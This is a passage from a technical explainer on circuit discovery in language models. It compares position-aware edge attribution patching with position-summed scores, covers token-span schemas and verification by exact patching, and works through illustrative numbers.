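To keep the circuit connected, Haklay and colleagues adapt the greedy algorithm of Hanna and colleagues, who compare it to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm with the aim reversed, so that it looks for the largest scores. The version for separate positions works as follows:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits at the final position.
2. Look at all unused edges that end at a node in the circuit. Add the one with the largest absolute score, and add the node where it starts if the circuit doesn't have it yet.
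3. Repeat the second step until the circuit has N edges, where N is the chosen size.
4. Remove every node that no path connects to a token embedding, along with its edges.

An attention edge adds the head's copy at another position to the circuit, and the search can then continue from there. This is how the circuit spreads from the final position to earlier tokens.

Suppose the head in the three-token example feeds the logits at position 3 through an edge with a score of 3. The embedding at position 1 feeds the head's value input at the same position through an edge with a score of 1.6. An edge between two unrelated nodes elsewhere in the model has a score of 5, and all remaining edges score below 1.6.

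With N = 4, the greedy algorithm first adds the edge from the head to the logits. It then adds the value link from position 1 (2.0), the query link from position 1 (1.8) and the edge from the embedding (1.6). These four form a complete path from the first token to the output. Taking the four largest scores instead would include the edge with a score of 5 and leave out the embedding, so no path would reach the logits.

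With N = 3, the greedy algorithm stops before it reaches the embedding, and the final pruning step removes everything it added. The circuit can therefore have far fewer than N edges, so researchers should report the number of edges after pruning.

Selecting edges requires no further runs of the model. A program can keep the candidate edges in a sorted queue and add a node's incoming edges to it when the node joins the circuit. A last-layer head at position 14 in GPT-2 small has 432 incoming edges within its position and 42 incoming attention edges. On the Greater-Than task, Haklay and colleagues found that the resulting circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-summed circuits to reach similar faithfulness.

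The algorithm uses absolute scores, so it also selects edges that work against the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues point out that selecting the highest signed scores would produce circuits that perform the task better but leave out parts of the model that matter because they reduce its performance.

A greedy search considers only one edge at a time, so a weak edge can block the way to several strong ones. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced it with integer linear programming, which searches for the set of N edges that has the highest total score while meeting certain connection rules. They also required a minimum share of edges with positive scores. They measured the gap between the circuits' faithfulness and that of the full model, averaged over circuit sizes. The new method reduced this gap in four of six model-task combinations and increased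 it in the other two. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the gap fell only from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

In early experiments, the edge sets found by linear programming had much higher total scores than the greedy ones but were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that inaccurate edge scores may be the limiting factor. Their linear programming method also scales poorly with the number of edges, so they left out larger models. Even on a 14-token prompt, treating positions separately gives GPT-2 small about 15 times as many edges, which makes the greedy algorithm more practical for PEAP.

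## What is lost when scores are summed over positions

When an edge's scores are summed over token positions, the circuit includes the edge at every position or at none. Haklay and colleagues describe two errors that can result. In *cancellation*, an important edge drops out because its scores have opposite signs at different positions. In *overestimation*, an edge with many small effects displaces an edge with one large effect.

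### Two ways to misrank an edge

The table gives invented scores for three edges on a four-token prompt.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Edge B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Edge C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |

Edge A ranks last by signed sum, although it has the two largest effects in the table. C ranks above B, although every copy of C has less than half the effect of B at position 1. A researcher who can keep two position-summed edges would choose C and B, while one who can keep two per-position edges would choose both copies of A.

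If an edge has to be either on at every position or off at every position, the signed sum still ranks edges correctly, at least to first order. It becomes misleading when the researcher wants to know at which positions an edge matters.

Cancellation can make scores misleading even in a position-summed circuit, because they estimate each edge's effect in the intact model. If removing other edges weakens A's effect at position 2, A's two effects no longer cancel, and leaving out A changes the metric.

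### How much the rankings differ on IOI

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They calculated EAP scores and combined them into one number per edge by three different rules:

- **Absolute sum.** Add the absolute scores over all positions and all prompts.
- **Signed sum.** Add the signed scores over positions within each prompt, then add the absolute values of these sums over prompts.
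- **Maximum.** Take the largest absolute score in each prompt, then add these over prompts.

They measured cancellation by comparing the edge rankings from the signed sum and the absolute sum, and overestimation by comparing the rankings from the maximum and the absolute sum. In each case they calculated what share of the top edges in one ranking was missing from the top edges of the other. As a control, they applied a single rule to three subsets of the data and compared the resulting lists.

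| Top edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The top 1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges is about 325 edges. Switching between the signed and the absolute sum replaces about 56 of them, while switching to different data replaces about 13. The order within the top 1% also changes. The rank correlation is 0.76 between the signed and absolute sums and 0.77 between the maximum and the absolute sum, compared with more than 0.98 in both controls.

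The absolute sum is the trusted ranking in the test for cancellation but the suspect one in the test for overestimation. This is consistent, since taking absolute values prevents cancellation but still rewards edges with small effects across many positions. However, it leaves both tests without an independent standard of importance. The 17.5% shows that the maximum and the absolute sum disagree, but we can't tell from the table which of them picks the better edges.

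A difference of this size may not affect how well a circuit works, either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC repeatedly on fresh samples of the same kind of prompt and compared the attention edges in the resulting circuits. Converted to the measure that Haklay and colleagues use, and assuming circuits of equal size, the differences were about 18% in a 70-million-parameter model and 51% in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, the circuits still implemented the same computation.

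### A smaller loss on a copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also checks directly for cancellation, on a task called Literal Sequence Copying. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target word. The corrupted prompt replaces the second copy of the five words with other random words, so the two prompts differ only at the last five positions.

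The check recalculated EAP-IG scores separately for each edge at each position. It covered 75 runs (five Pythia models × five selections of words by frequency × three samples of each selection). Summing the signed scores over positions cancelled 7–13% of the total absolute attribution. Between 64% and 74% of the attribution was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

By the same measure, the two-token example from the start, with scores of 2 and −1.5, loses 86% of its attribution. Cancellation removes equal amounts of positive and negative attribution, so a loss of 7–13% means that only 3.5–6.5% of all attribution has the opposite sign to its edge's total.

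This figure can't be compared directly with the 17.1% on IOI, because one is a share of attribution and the other is a share of edges on a list. A 10% loss of total attribution would leave the ranking unchanged if every edge lost exactly 10%, but it could also come from one edge in ten losing everything and the others nothing, in which case the affected edges would all fall off the list. Large edges also dominate the attribution total, whereas most changes to a list involve edges near the cutoff, where a small loss is enough to change their order.

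The experiments differ in other ways that affect how much cancellation they can detect. In the copying task, only five positions can have non-zero scores, compared with nearly all positions in the IOI prompts. Haklay and colleagues also took absolute values separately for each prompt, while the copying check combined the prompts first. If an edge has scores of 5 and −5 on one prompt and −5 and 5 on the next, combining the prompts first gives an average of zero at both positions, so the check misses the cancellation.

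The IOI result gives reason for caution when using signed sums to choose a short list of edges, but the copying result suggests that they can still be adequate for comparing overall attribution patterns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared attribution patterns across word frequencies and found similarities of 0.948–0.987 with summed scores and 0.949–0.982 with positions kept separate, where 1 means identical.

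Only the separate position scores showed that edges shared by two circuits had one to two percentage points more of their attribution at different positions when the circuits came from different word frequencies. The paper does not interpret this as a difference in function, because it didn't test circuits restricted to particular positions.

### Faithfulness and circuit size on Greater-Than

Haklay and colleagues tested such circuits on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. They used 500 examples to find the circuits and another 500 to evaluate them, and kept only prompts that the model completes with a valid year. Each of the 12 positions has the same role in every prompt, so they could average the scores separately at each position.

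They then compared PEAP circuits of increasing size with circuits from position-summed EAP, using two measures of faithfulness. *Soft faithfulness* is the circuit's probability difference between valid and invalid years, divided by the full model's. *Hard faithfulness* is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same token. They consider hard faithfulness closer to the model's actual behaviour.

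As noted in the previous section, PEAP needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Haklay and colleagues also found an advantage on IOI and Winobias, where they first had to group tokens into spans.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summing. PEAP ranks edges by their per-position scores, restricts each edge to the positions where it is selected, and adds attention edges that plain EAP doesn't score. Any of these could account for part of the improvement.

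### What counts as one edge

The size of the advantage depends on how one counts the edges of a position-summed circuit. An edge that is on at all 12 positions could count as one edge or as 12.

Haklay and colleagues write that a non-positional circuit must include the same edges at all positions, which suggests that they count every copy of an edge. The circuit-size axis in their plot has labels up to 2¹⁷, or 131,072, about four times the number of edges in the position-summed graph. This is consistent with counting every copy but doesn't prove it, because position-aware circuits can also be that large.

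Counting every copy makes position-summed circuits look larger than they need to be. In the Greater-Than prompts, the clean and corrupted versions first differ at the eighth token. Corrupting an edge at positions 1 to 7 has no effect, so one could remove seven of each edge's 12 copies without changing the circuit's output. About 2,000 edges end at the logits, the last MLP or a query in the last layer, and for these only the copy at the final position can affect the prediction.

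If each distinct edge counted once, a hundredfold advantage for PEAP would still be at least eightfold. Suppose a position-summed circuit has n edges, counted as 12n, and an equally faithful PEAP circuit has N edges. A hundredfold advantage means that 12n = 100N, so n is about 8.3N, while the PEAP circuit has at most N distinct edges.

This estimate leaves out attention edges. On a 12-token prompt, each head has 3 × 78 = 234 of them. If the published count includes all of these for every head in a position-summed circuit, a circuit with 200 edges and 40 heads has a size of 2,400 + 9,360 = 11,760, or about 59 for each of the 200 edges. A hundredfold advantage could then shrink to less than twofold. So the claim that PEAP circuits are smaller is well supported for edges at individual positions but uncertain for distinct components.

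One alternative is to count the bits needed to write the circuit down. Picking one of the 32,491 position-summed edges takes about 15 bits, and picking one of the 423,588 per-position edges in the full Greater-Than graph takes about 19. A per-position edge therefore takes about a quarter more bits than a position-summed edge, whereas counting copies makes a position-summed edge count as 12 per-position edges.

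A further experiment could show where PEAP's advantage comes from by switching on each edge of a PEAP circuit at all positions and measuring faithfulness again, which needs only forward passes. If faithfulness stays high with fewer distinct edges than a position-summed circuit needs, PEAP has found better components. If it falls, much of the benefit comes from restricting edges to particular positions.

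### Reasons to sum anyway

Keeping positions separate means estimating more scores from the same data, and more scores produce larger outliers by chance. The effect is modest on Greater-Than, where at most 173,975 per-position edges can have non-zero scores, compared with 32,491 position-summed edges. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of n pure-noise scores is about √(2 ln n) standard errors, which is 4.9 for the per-position edges and 4.6 for the position-summed edges. Using about 16% more prompts, or 580 instead of 500, would make up for the difference.

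Summing can also make an individual score more or less reliable, depending on how the edge's effect is distributed across positions. If the errors at k positions are independent and equally large, the error in their sum is √k times as large as each one. Summing then makes the score √k times more reliable for an edge with the same effect at every position, because the summed effect is k times as large, and √k times less reliable for an edge that acts at only one position, because the other positions add only noise. For the five relevant positions in Greater-Than, √k is about 2.2. In the copying task, where most of the attribution is at the last position, summing probably hurts more edges than it helps.

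A stronger reason to sum is that circuits should carry over to new prompts. A position-summed circuit applies to a prompt of any length, while a per-position circuit requires a rule for matching tokens between prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) sums each feature's scores over positions because it studies the same fact in several phrasings, whose tokens don't line up.

Finer units can also vary more from prompt to prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected the top 10% of units separately for each prompt and measured what share also appeared in at least half of the other prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP layers but only 3.9% for individual neurons, though the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. Splitting nodes by position might also make circuits less consistent across prompts but more task-specific. This experiment can't confirm that,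 because it always summed scores over positions, and going from layers to neurons multiplied the number of nodes by 300 to 1,000, far more than splitting by position would on a short prompt.

The sum is sometimes the right quantity. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the sentence in which a language model commits to a deceptive answer. It adds up each head's scores over all the tokens of that sentence, then patches the whole sentence at once. The summed score is the first-order estimate of that patch's effect. By contrast, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses PEAP to study models that grade text, because such a model has to compare separate parts of the prompt, such as a premise and a hypothesis. A sum over the whole prompt would not show which part an edge reads from.

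Summing also makes a graph easier to read. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in image-generating diffusion models. Merging the copies of each feature made its graphs about 12 times smaller for image features and six times smaller for text features. *DifFRACT* notes that merging could hide structure when scores cancel, but cancellation did not appear to be the main limitation for the features it analysed.

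### Absolute sums and maxima

The absolute sum and the maximum rank edges better than the signed sum in some cases, and they need no extra passes and little extra memory. In the table of three edges, the absolute sum moves A to the top but still ranks C above B. The maximum gives the order A, B, C, which avoids both errors.

Both rules discard the positions where an edge acts, so the circuit still includes the edge at every position. Taking absolute values also means the score no longer approximates the effect of corrupting the whole edge. Edge A has an absolute sum of 10, yet corrupting it at every position should barely change the metric. A program can recover some of the lost information by storing the position of the largest score along with its value, which takes two numbers per edge instead of T.

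The absolute sum works badly on long prompts because errors no longer cancel. If every score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the absolute errors average 0.8σ and add up to about 800σ over 1,000 positions. An edge with errors twice as large gets about 1,600σ and could rank above an edge with a real effect of 100σ at one position. The largest error among 1,000 positions is about 4σ, so taking the maximum would still pick out the real effect.

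But the maximum depends on only one position. An edge with a single effect of 4 gets the same score as an edge with ten such effects, and one unusual score can decide the ranking. A compromise is to take the square root of the sum of the squared scores, which gives 7.1 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. Large effects then count most, but repeated ones still add to the score.

*Circuit-Diff* uses a general form of this rule to combine a feature's scores from m prompts. With Φ_p as the score on prompt p, the combined score is

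((1/m) Σ Φ_p^ρ)^(1/ρ), summed over the m prompts.

Setting ρ to 1/2 favours features that recur across phrasings, and setting it to 2 favours those with a strong effect on any one phrasing. The same formula would work for absolute scores at different positions. With ρ = 1 it ranks edges in the same order as the absolute sum, and as ρ increases it approaches the maximum. *Circuit-Diff* also discards features that change in opposite directions on different prompts. Doing this across positions would wrongly remove edge A.

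A maximum can also show which positions to leave out. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how subject–verb agreement develops during training. For each token position, it takes the largest absolute relevance patching score of any MLP neuron in the model. These maxima stayed small at the two positions that hold the word "the", and no relevant head moved information from those positions, so the study excluded them. This reduces the number of scores while keeping the remaining positions separate.

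As of 2026, no study seems to have compared the faithfulness of equal-sized circuits built from signed sums, absolute sums and maxima. The IOI rankings from Haklay and colleagues are the closest substitute. When prompts line up token by token, there is little reason to use any of these rules, since the same passes already give every per-position score. The rules are more useful when positions don't line up, because a program can apply them within each prompt before averaging.

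Researchers who want a simple graph can also postpone summing over positions. *DifFRACT* keeps positions separate while it searches for important features, and merges each feature's copies from different positions only after the search. If it merged them earlier, a feature whose scores cancelled across positions would never enter the graph. It also keeps a map of where each merged feature is active, so readers can still look up the positions.

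## Grouping tokens into spans when prompts differ in length

Researchers usually average scores over hundreds of examples before they select a circuit. If they score each position separately, averaging works only if each position has the same role in every prompt. In the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", position 10 holds the repeated name. In "Then, Matthew and Michael had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", position 10 is a comma and the repeated name is at position 13.

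To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide every prompt into the same ordered list of labelled *spans*, which are runs of neighbouring tokens. They call this list a *schema*. Each edge then gets one score per span, which researchers can average across prompts.

### Earlier ways to line up prompts

The simplest solution is to generate all prompts from one template with a fixed number of tokens, as in Greater-Than. Another solution is to label a few important tokens by hand. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used five roles that occur in all 15 of their templates: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the token after it, the second mention of the subject, and the last token. This was enough to describe a faithful circuit, but someone has to know which roles matter before the search begins.

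For an experiment that patched each layer at each position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept only the three templates in which the names fall at the same positions. They also reported results separately for each of their five ways of corrupting the prompt, because each changes different positions. They suggested using semantic labels instead of positions but left this to future work.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treats templated and free text differently. For templated sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", it averages each feature's effect over examples separately at each position. In the resulting circuit, features at the subject's position detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and attention later moves this information to the end of the clause. For free text, such as the biographies in the classifier experiment, it first sums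 each feature's effects over all positions and then averages over examples. Each feature appears in this circuit only once, so the circuit can't show information moving between positions.

Schemas line up different examples, but the clean and corrupted prompts within a pair must also have the same number of tokens, because EAP subtracts their activations position by position. CircuitKIT, by Seth and colleagues, checks for this and by default discards pairs of unequal length. Users can instead add neutral tokens to the corrupted prompt.

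Scores can also cancel if the pairs point in different directions. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the clean prompt deserves the higher rating in half the pairs and the lower in the other half. A plain average would cancel much of the signal, so the method corrects for each pair's direction before combining the scores.

### From token scores to span scores

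The table applies the schema that Haklay and colleagues wrote by hand for IOI to the two prompts above.

| Span | First prompt | Positions | Second prompt | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | 1 | Then, | 1–2 |
| Indirect object | Mary | 2 | Matthew | 3 |
| "and" | and | 3 | and | 4 |
| Subject | John | 4 | Michael | 5 |
| Word after subject | went | 5 | had | 6 |
| First action | to the store, | 6–9 | a long argument, and afterwards | 7–12 |
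| Repeated subject | John | 10 | Michael | 13 |
| Second action | gave a drink | 11–13 | said | 14 |
| Last word | to | 14 | to | 15 |

PEAP finds and tests a circuit with this schema in four steps:

1. Run PEAP on each prompt as usual and score every edge between tokens.
2. Build an *abstract graph*, which has the same form as the graph for a prompt of k tokens, where k is the number of spans. Here k is 9.
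3. Add up the token-level scores that belong to each edge of the abstract graph, average the sums over all prompts, and run the greedy algorithm on the result.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, replace each of its edges with all the matching token-level edges, and corrupt the rest.

If f_x(e) is the set of token-level edges in prompt x that belong to the abstract edge e, and g_x is the token-level score, the score of e over a dataset D is

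g_S(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ g_x(e′), where the inner sum runs over e′ in f_x(e).

This example uses invented scores for one edge from an MLP to a later head. At the first action, the scores are 0.4, 0, 0.3 and −0.1 in the first prompt, which sum to 0.6. In the second prompt, they are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.1, 0 and 0.2, which sum to 0.8. The span score is the average of the two sums, 0.7. At the repeated subject, the scores are 3 and 5, so the span score is 4. Averaging by position number instead would combine the 3 at position 10 in the first prompt with the −0.1 at the comma in the second, giving 1.45.

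An attention edge between two spans links each token in one span to each token in the other. A value link from the first action to the second action becomes 4 × 3 = 12 token-level links in the first prompt and 6 × 1 = 6 in the second. The same abstract circuit therefore has a different size on each prompt, and Haklay and colleagues report the average.

### Between one score and T scores

A schema can produce either kind of score from the earlier sections, or something in between. The method keeps all per-position scores if every token is its own span, and gives every edge within a position a single score summed over positions if the whole prompt is one span.

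The size of the abstract graph depends on k instead of T. With nine spans, the edge formula for GPT-2 small gives 311,859 edges, about half the average of 593,474 that Haklay and colleagues count for their IOI prompts. The reduction is much larger on long prompts. Dividing 1,024 tokens into nine spans reduces the storage needed for 32-bit scores from about 1 GB to 1.2 MB.

The model still has to process all T tokens, so the passes take as much compute and memory as before. The program must also score every token-level edge, including the attention edges, whose number grows with T². However, it can add each score to its span's total immediately and then discard it.

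Summing within a span can cause the same cancellation as summing over the whole prompt. In an IOI example from the appendix of Haklay and colleagues, a language model put "Jason and Crystal" into one span called "Primary Subjects", although one name is the right answer and the other is the wrong one. The metric is the difference between their logits, so edges that carry information about the two names may well have scores of opposite sign.

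Researchers can check, without extra passes, whether positive and negative scores cancel within a span. For each span, the program keeps the sum of the absolute scores alongside the signed sum. If the signed sum is much smaller in magnitude for many important edges, the span probably needs splitting.

Long spans also have an advantage in the ranking, because many small scores can add up to a large one. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) avoids this by averaging token-to-token scores over each pair of sentences. But averaging shrinks isolated effects. If one link between the two action spans has a score of 6 and all others have a score of zero, the average is 0.5 in the first prompt and 1 in the second, while the sum is 6 in both. PEAP also treats the links as a group when it tests a circuit, and the sum estimates the effect of corrupting the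 whole group.

A third option is to combine the tokens before scoring anything. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages the model's hidden states over each turn of a conversation and builds a graph with nodes for each turn. This keeps graphs of long conversations small, but it gives every token in a turn equal weight, even though earlier research found that models often concentrate information at particular tokens, such as the full stop after a sentence or the last token of a name. PEAP's schemas combine scores only after the model has processed each token separately, so researchers can still examine individual tokens in a span if they save the token-level scores.

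### Automatic schemas

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the dataset and the model, so Haklay and colleagues also use a language model to write one. They sample three groups of five examples and ask it for a candidate schema for each group. They then give the language model all 15 examples and the three candidates, and it combines the candidates into one schema.

Next, the language model applies this schema to each of the 15 examples. A program checks that the spans are complete and in the right order, and that every token belongs to exactly one of them. After an error, the language model gets an explanation and tries again, up to three times. If the schema works on fewer than 80% of the examples, the process starts over.

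Once a schema passes, the language model applies it to the full dataset, one example per call. Haklay and colleagues accept the result if at least 90% of the examples are valid, and exclude the invalid ones.

**The saliency mask.** A language model that sees only the text can't know which tokens matter to the model under study. Haklay and colleagues therefore add a *saliency mask*, which marks each token as important or not. For a token with embedding e_t, they multiply the embedding by the gradient of the metric at that embedding and take the norm of the result, s(t). In a prompt of n tokens, the mask marks token t if

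exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(i)) > 1/n, summed over all n tokens.

They instruct the language model to give a token its own span if the mask marks that role in many examples.

This rule marks a token when exp(s(t)) is above the prompt's average, so the result depends on the scale of the metric. With scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, it marks the last two tokens. If the metric is ten times as large, the scores are 1, 1, 3 and 5, and it marks only the last one. Anyone who uses this rule with a new metric should check how many tokens it marks.

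In the five IOI examples that Haklay and colleagues print, the mask always marks all three names, but it marks the "and" between the first two names in only two examples and never marks the final "to". The model predicts the next name at that final position, but the embedding of "to" has little influence on which name it predicts. The instructions therefore separately require the last token to have its own span.

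Computing the mask takes one forward and one backward pass for each of the 15 examples, or 30 passes in total. This adds 2% to the 1,500 passes that EAP needs for 500 prompt pairs.

The language-model calls add more to the compute budget. One run takes at least four calls to write the schema, 15 to test it and 1,000 to apply it to 500 discovery and 500 evaluation examples. Haklay and colleagues ran the pipeline three times for each method and dataset and kept the run with the most valid examples, for a total of at least 3,057 calls per method and dataset. For templated data, it should be possible to apply the schema once per template and copy the result. IOI would then need 15 calls per run for this step instead of 1,000.

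Repeated runs were necessary because validity varied widely with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For IOI prompts in GPT-2 small without the mask, it was 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% in the three runs. Across all datasets and methods, 28 of 42 runs reached 90%. In the selected runs, Claude agreed with a human on how to apply the schema for 81.5–100% of the spans. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not meet the thresholds. All three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer errors.

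### Faithfulness on three tasks

Haklay and colleagues compared circuits from human schemas, automatic schemas with and without the mask, and position-summed EAP. They tested GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than, and Llama-3-8B on IOI and Winobias. Llama-3-8B could not do Greater-Than because it splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token.

In all four cases, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-summed circuits. These sizes count every token-level copy of an edge, which favours the position-aware circuits, as the previous section explained.

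On the Greater-Than task, the automatic schema with the mask did about as well as the human one. Without the mask, small circuits were less faithful but large ones were more faithful. The schema without the mask put all four digits of the starting year into one span, while the other two schemas separated the century from the last two digits.

Part of the difference at small sizes may come from how edges are counted. The century token and everything before it are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so edges at those positions have a score of zero. So merging the century with the last two digits doesn't change the span scores of edges within a position, but each of these edges now counts twice.

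On IOI, automatic schemas gave circuits in GPT-2 small about as faithful as those from the human schema. In Llama-3-8B, automatic schemas did slightly better in the main comparison, but the schemas did not differ significantly across all three runs, so this is weak evidence that automatic schemas are better. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema may not suit the larger model, since it builds on research on GPT-2 small.

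**Winobias.** In a typical prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model must complete a second sentence naming the person "she" refers to. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B often chooses "nurse". The main experiment uses only prompts on which the model makes this kind of biased error. Adding the mask improved the automatic schema and made it comparable to the human one. Over all runs, however, the human schema generally gave the best hard faithfulness and found important components at smaller circuit sizes.

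Some small Winobias circuits often gave the right answer, although the full model was wrong on every prompt. Larger circuits increasingly reproduced the biased answer. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers, but they did not analyse the components.

*Judge Circuits* provides evidence from larger models and less uniform text. It used PEAP on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, each on five grading tasks. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 edges in a corrupted run recovered nearly all of the difference in the model's rating. For Gemma-3-12B, recovery stayed near zero on two tasks. To compare circuits from different tasks, *Judge Circuits* ignored token positions and counted the edges and components that the circuits shared.

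### Fixed order and the choice of schema

A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt. Some IOI prompts name the indirect object first, and others name the subject first. Attention can carry information only forwards, so a link from the indirect object to the subject exists only in the first group. Haklay and colleagues therefore split IOI into two datasets with separate schemas. For Winobias, they made eight datasets, separating prompts by the order of the answers, the pronoun and whether the right answer fits a gender stereotype. Each dataset needs its own examples and circuit search. Putting both IOI names into one span would avoid the split but mix their scores.

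There is also no standard for judging which schema is right. The validity check shows only that the language model followed the schema, and agreement with a human shows only that it did so sensibly. Neither shows that the spans match the steps of computation in the model being studied. Haklay and colleagues compare schemas by the faithfulness and size of the resulting circuits, which requires a circuit search for each schema. A researcher who compares many schemas this way should choose one using one set of prompts and report its faithfulness on another, because the best of many results will partly reflect chance.

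## Checking a shortlist with exact patching

A ranking based on gradient estimates can place an unimportant node near the top (a false positive) or an important one far down (a false negative). Exact patching of the top nodes removes the false positives, because each run replaces an estimate with a measured effect. It does not recover the false negatives, because they never reach the shortlist.

Some exact runs are also necessary to check the estimates' accuracy. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied attribution patching to two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, then patched selected layers exactly. The correlation between the estimates and the exact effects was 0.946 in the first model and 0.089 in the second. When a direction in the instruction was reversed, such as "left" to "right", the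 estimates for four layers of the second model were close to zero, but the exact effects were strongly negative.

A shortlist of a given size covers less of the model when token positions are kept separate. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, so 100 exact patching runs can check 64% of them. On a 14-token prompt, counting each head and MLP once per position gives 2,184 candidates, and 100 runs can check 4.6% of them. On the IOI pair, the last five positions have 780 candidates, and 100 runs can check 13% of them.

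Splitting nodes by token position also creates more chances to miss something. If a circuit has 10 important nodes and the estimate has a 2% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing at least one is 18%. If every node matters at three positions, there are 30 important copies and the chance rises to 45%. This assumes independent errors and the same miss rate for copies as for whole nodes, which may be too pessimistic. Kramár and colleagues expect gradient estimates to work better for smaller components, whose effects are closer to linear.

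### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with other fast substitutes for exact patching. Each node in their study pairs a site with a token position. The sites are either single MLP neurons or the query, key, value and output of each attention head. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

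Their measure, the *cost of verified recall*, is the number of forward passes a method needs to find and exactly measure the K nodes with the largest true effects. It includes the passes for the estimates and one pass for each node checked, in order of estimated size. This example uses invented effects for six nodes:

| Node | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
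| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 |
| F | 0.1 | 6 |

Node B has the largest true effect and is checked second. With the three passes for the estimates, K = 1 takes five passes in total. F, a false negative, has the second largest effect but is ranked last, so the researcher has to check every node to find it, and K = 2 takes nine passes. The false positive, A, adds one unnecessary check. In practice, the researcher would probably stop after B or C and miss F. Computing the measure requires knowing the true effects, so researchers can use it to compare methods but not to decide when to stop checking.

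No method can find K nodes in fewer than K passes. The other extreme is to patch every node. Pythia-12B has 5,760 attention sites at each position, so the study's 15-token IOI prompt has 86,400 attention nodes. A seven-token prompt about which country a city is in has about 5.2 million neuron nodes.

Patching all 2.7 billion neuron nodes of Chinchilla 70B for a single pair of 1,024-token prompts would take about 4 × 10²³ operations by the 2PT rule, or about two thirds of the compute used to train the model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

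Between these extremes, attribution patching clearly beat every alternative. AtP\*, which adds GradDrop and the query and key correction, was even better at finding nodes that the plain version missed. The strict measure requires finding all K nodes, so one badly underrated node can determine the total compute. Kramár and colleagues therefore also calculated the compute needed to find 90% of them, and found that AtP\* missed only a small minority of nodes.

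AtP\* was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages than on carefully matched prompts. But it looked notably worse on IOI when the exact runs put clean activations into the corrupted prompt instead of the reverse, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation. Researchers who patch in that direction have more reason to check the shortlist with exact patching.

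### What an exact check takes

The study counts every check as a full forward pass, but a check at a single position can take much less computation. Patching a node changes activations only in later layers, and only at its own position and those after it. A program that stores the clean run's activations, including keys and values, can reuse those that patching leaves unchanged. This saves about three quarters of the arithmetic, averaged over all layers and positions.

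On the IOI pair, patching one of the last five positions requires recomputing an average of three of the 14 positions, in about half of the layers. Checking all 780 copies that can have an effect takes about as much arithmetic as 85 full passes. The saving in time is smaller than the saving in arithmetic, because a GPU processes such small pieces of work inefficiently. For a graph this small, a researcher can skip the shortlist and measure every node.

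There are too many edges to check each one with exact patching, and even checking a shortlist takes many passes over a full dataset. EAP takes 1,500 passes for 500 prompt pairs, and checking 100 edges on every pair takes another 50,000. Checking them on 50 randomly chosen pairs takes 5,000. If an edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 50 pairs has a standard error of 0.07, which is precise enough to confirm a large effect. With a schema, one run per prompt can patch all the token-level edges that belong to one edge between spans.

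### Patching groups of nodes

Patching many nodes at once also reduces the number of exact runs. Kramár and colleagues compared three methods that do this, all of which assume that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

**Blocks.** The program shuffles the nodes, divides them into blocks of equal size and patches each block once. It then checks individual nodes, starting with the block that had the largest effect. Larger blocks reduce the number of runs in the first stage but increase it in the second. Suppose there are N nodes in blocks of size s, and k of the blocks contain an important node. Patching every block and then every node in those k blocks takes N/s + ks runs. This total is smallest, at 2√(kN), when s = √(N/k). For the 86,400 attention nodes and k = 10, the best block size is about 93 nodes, and the total is about 1,860 runs.

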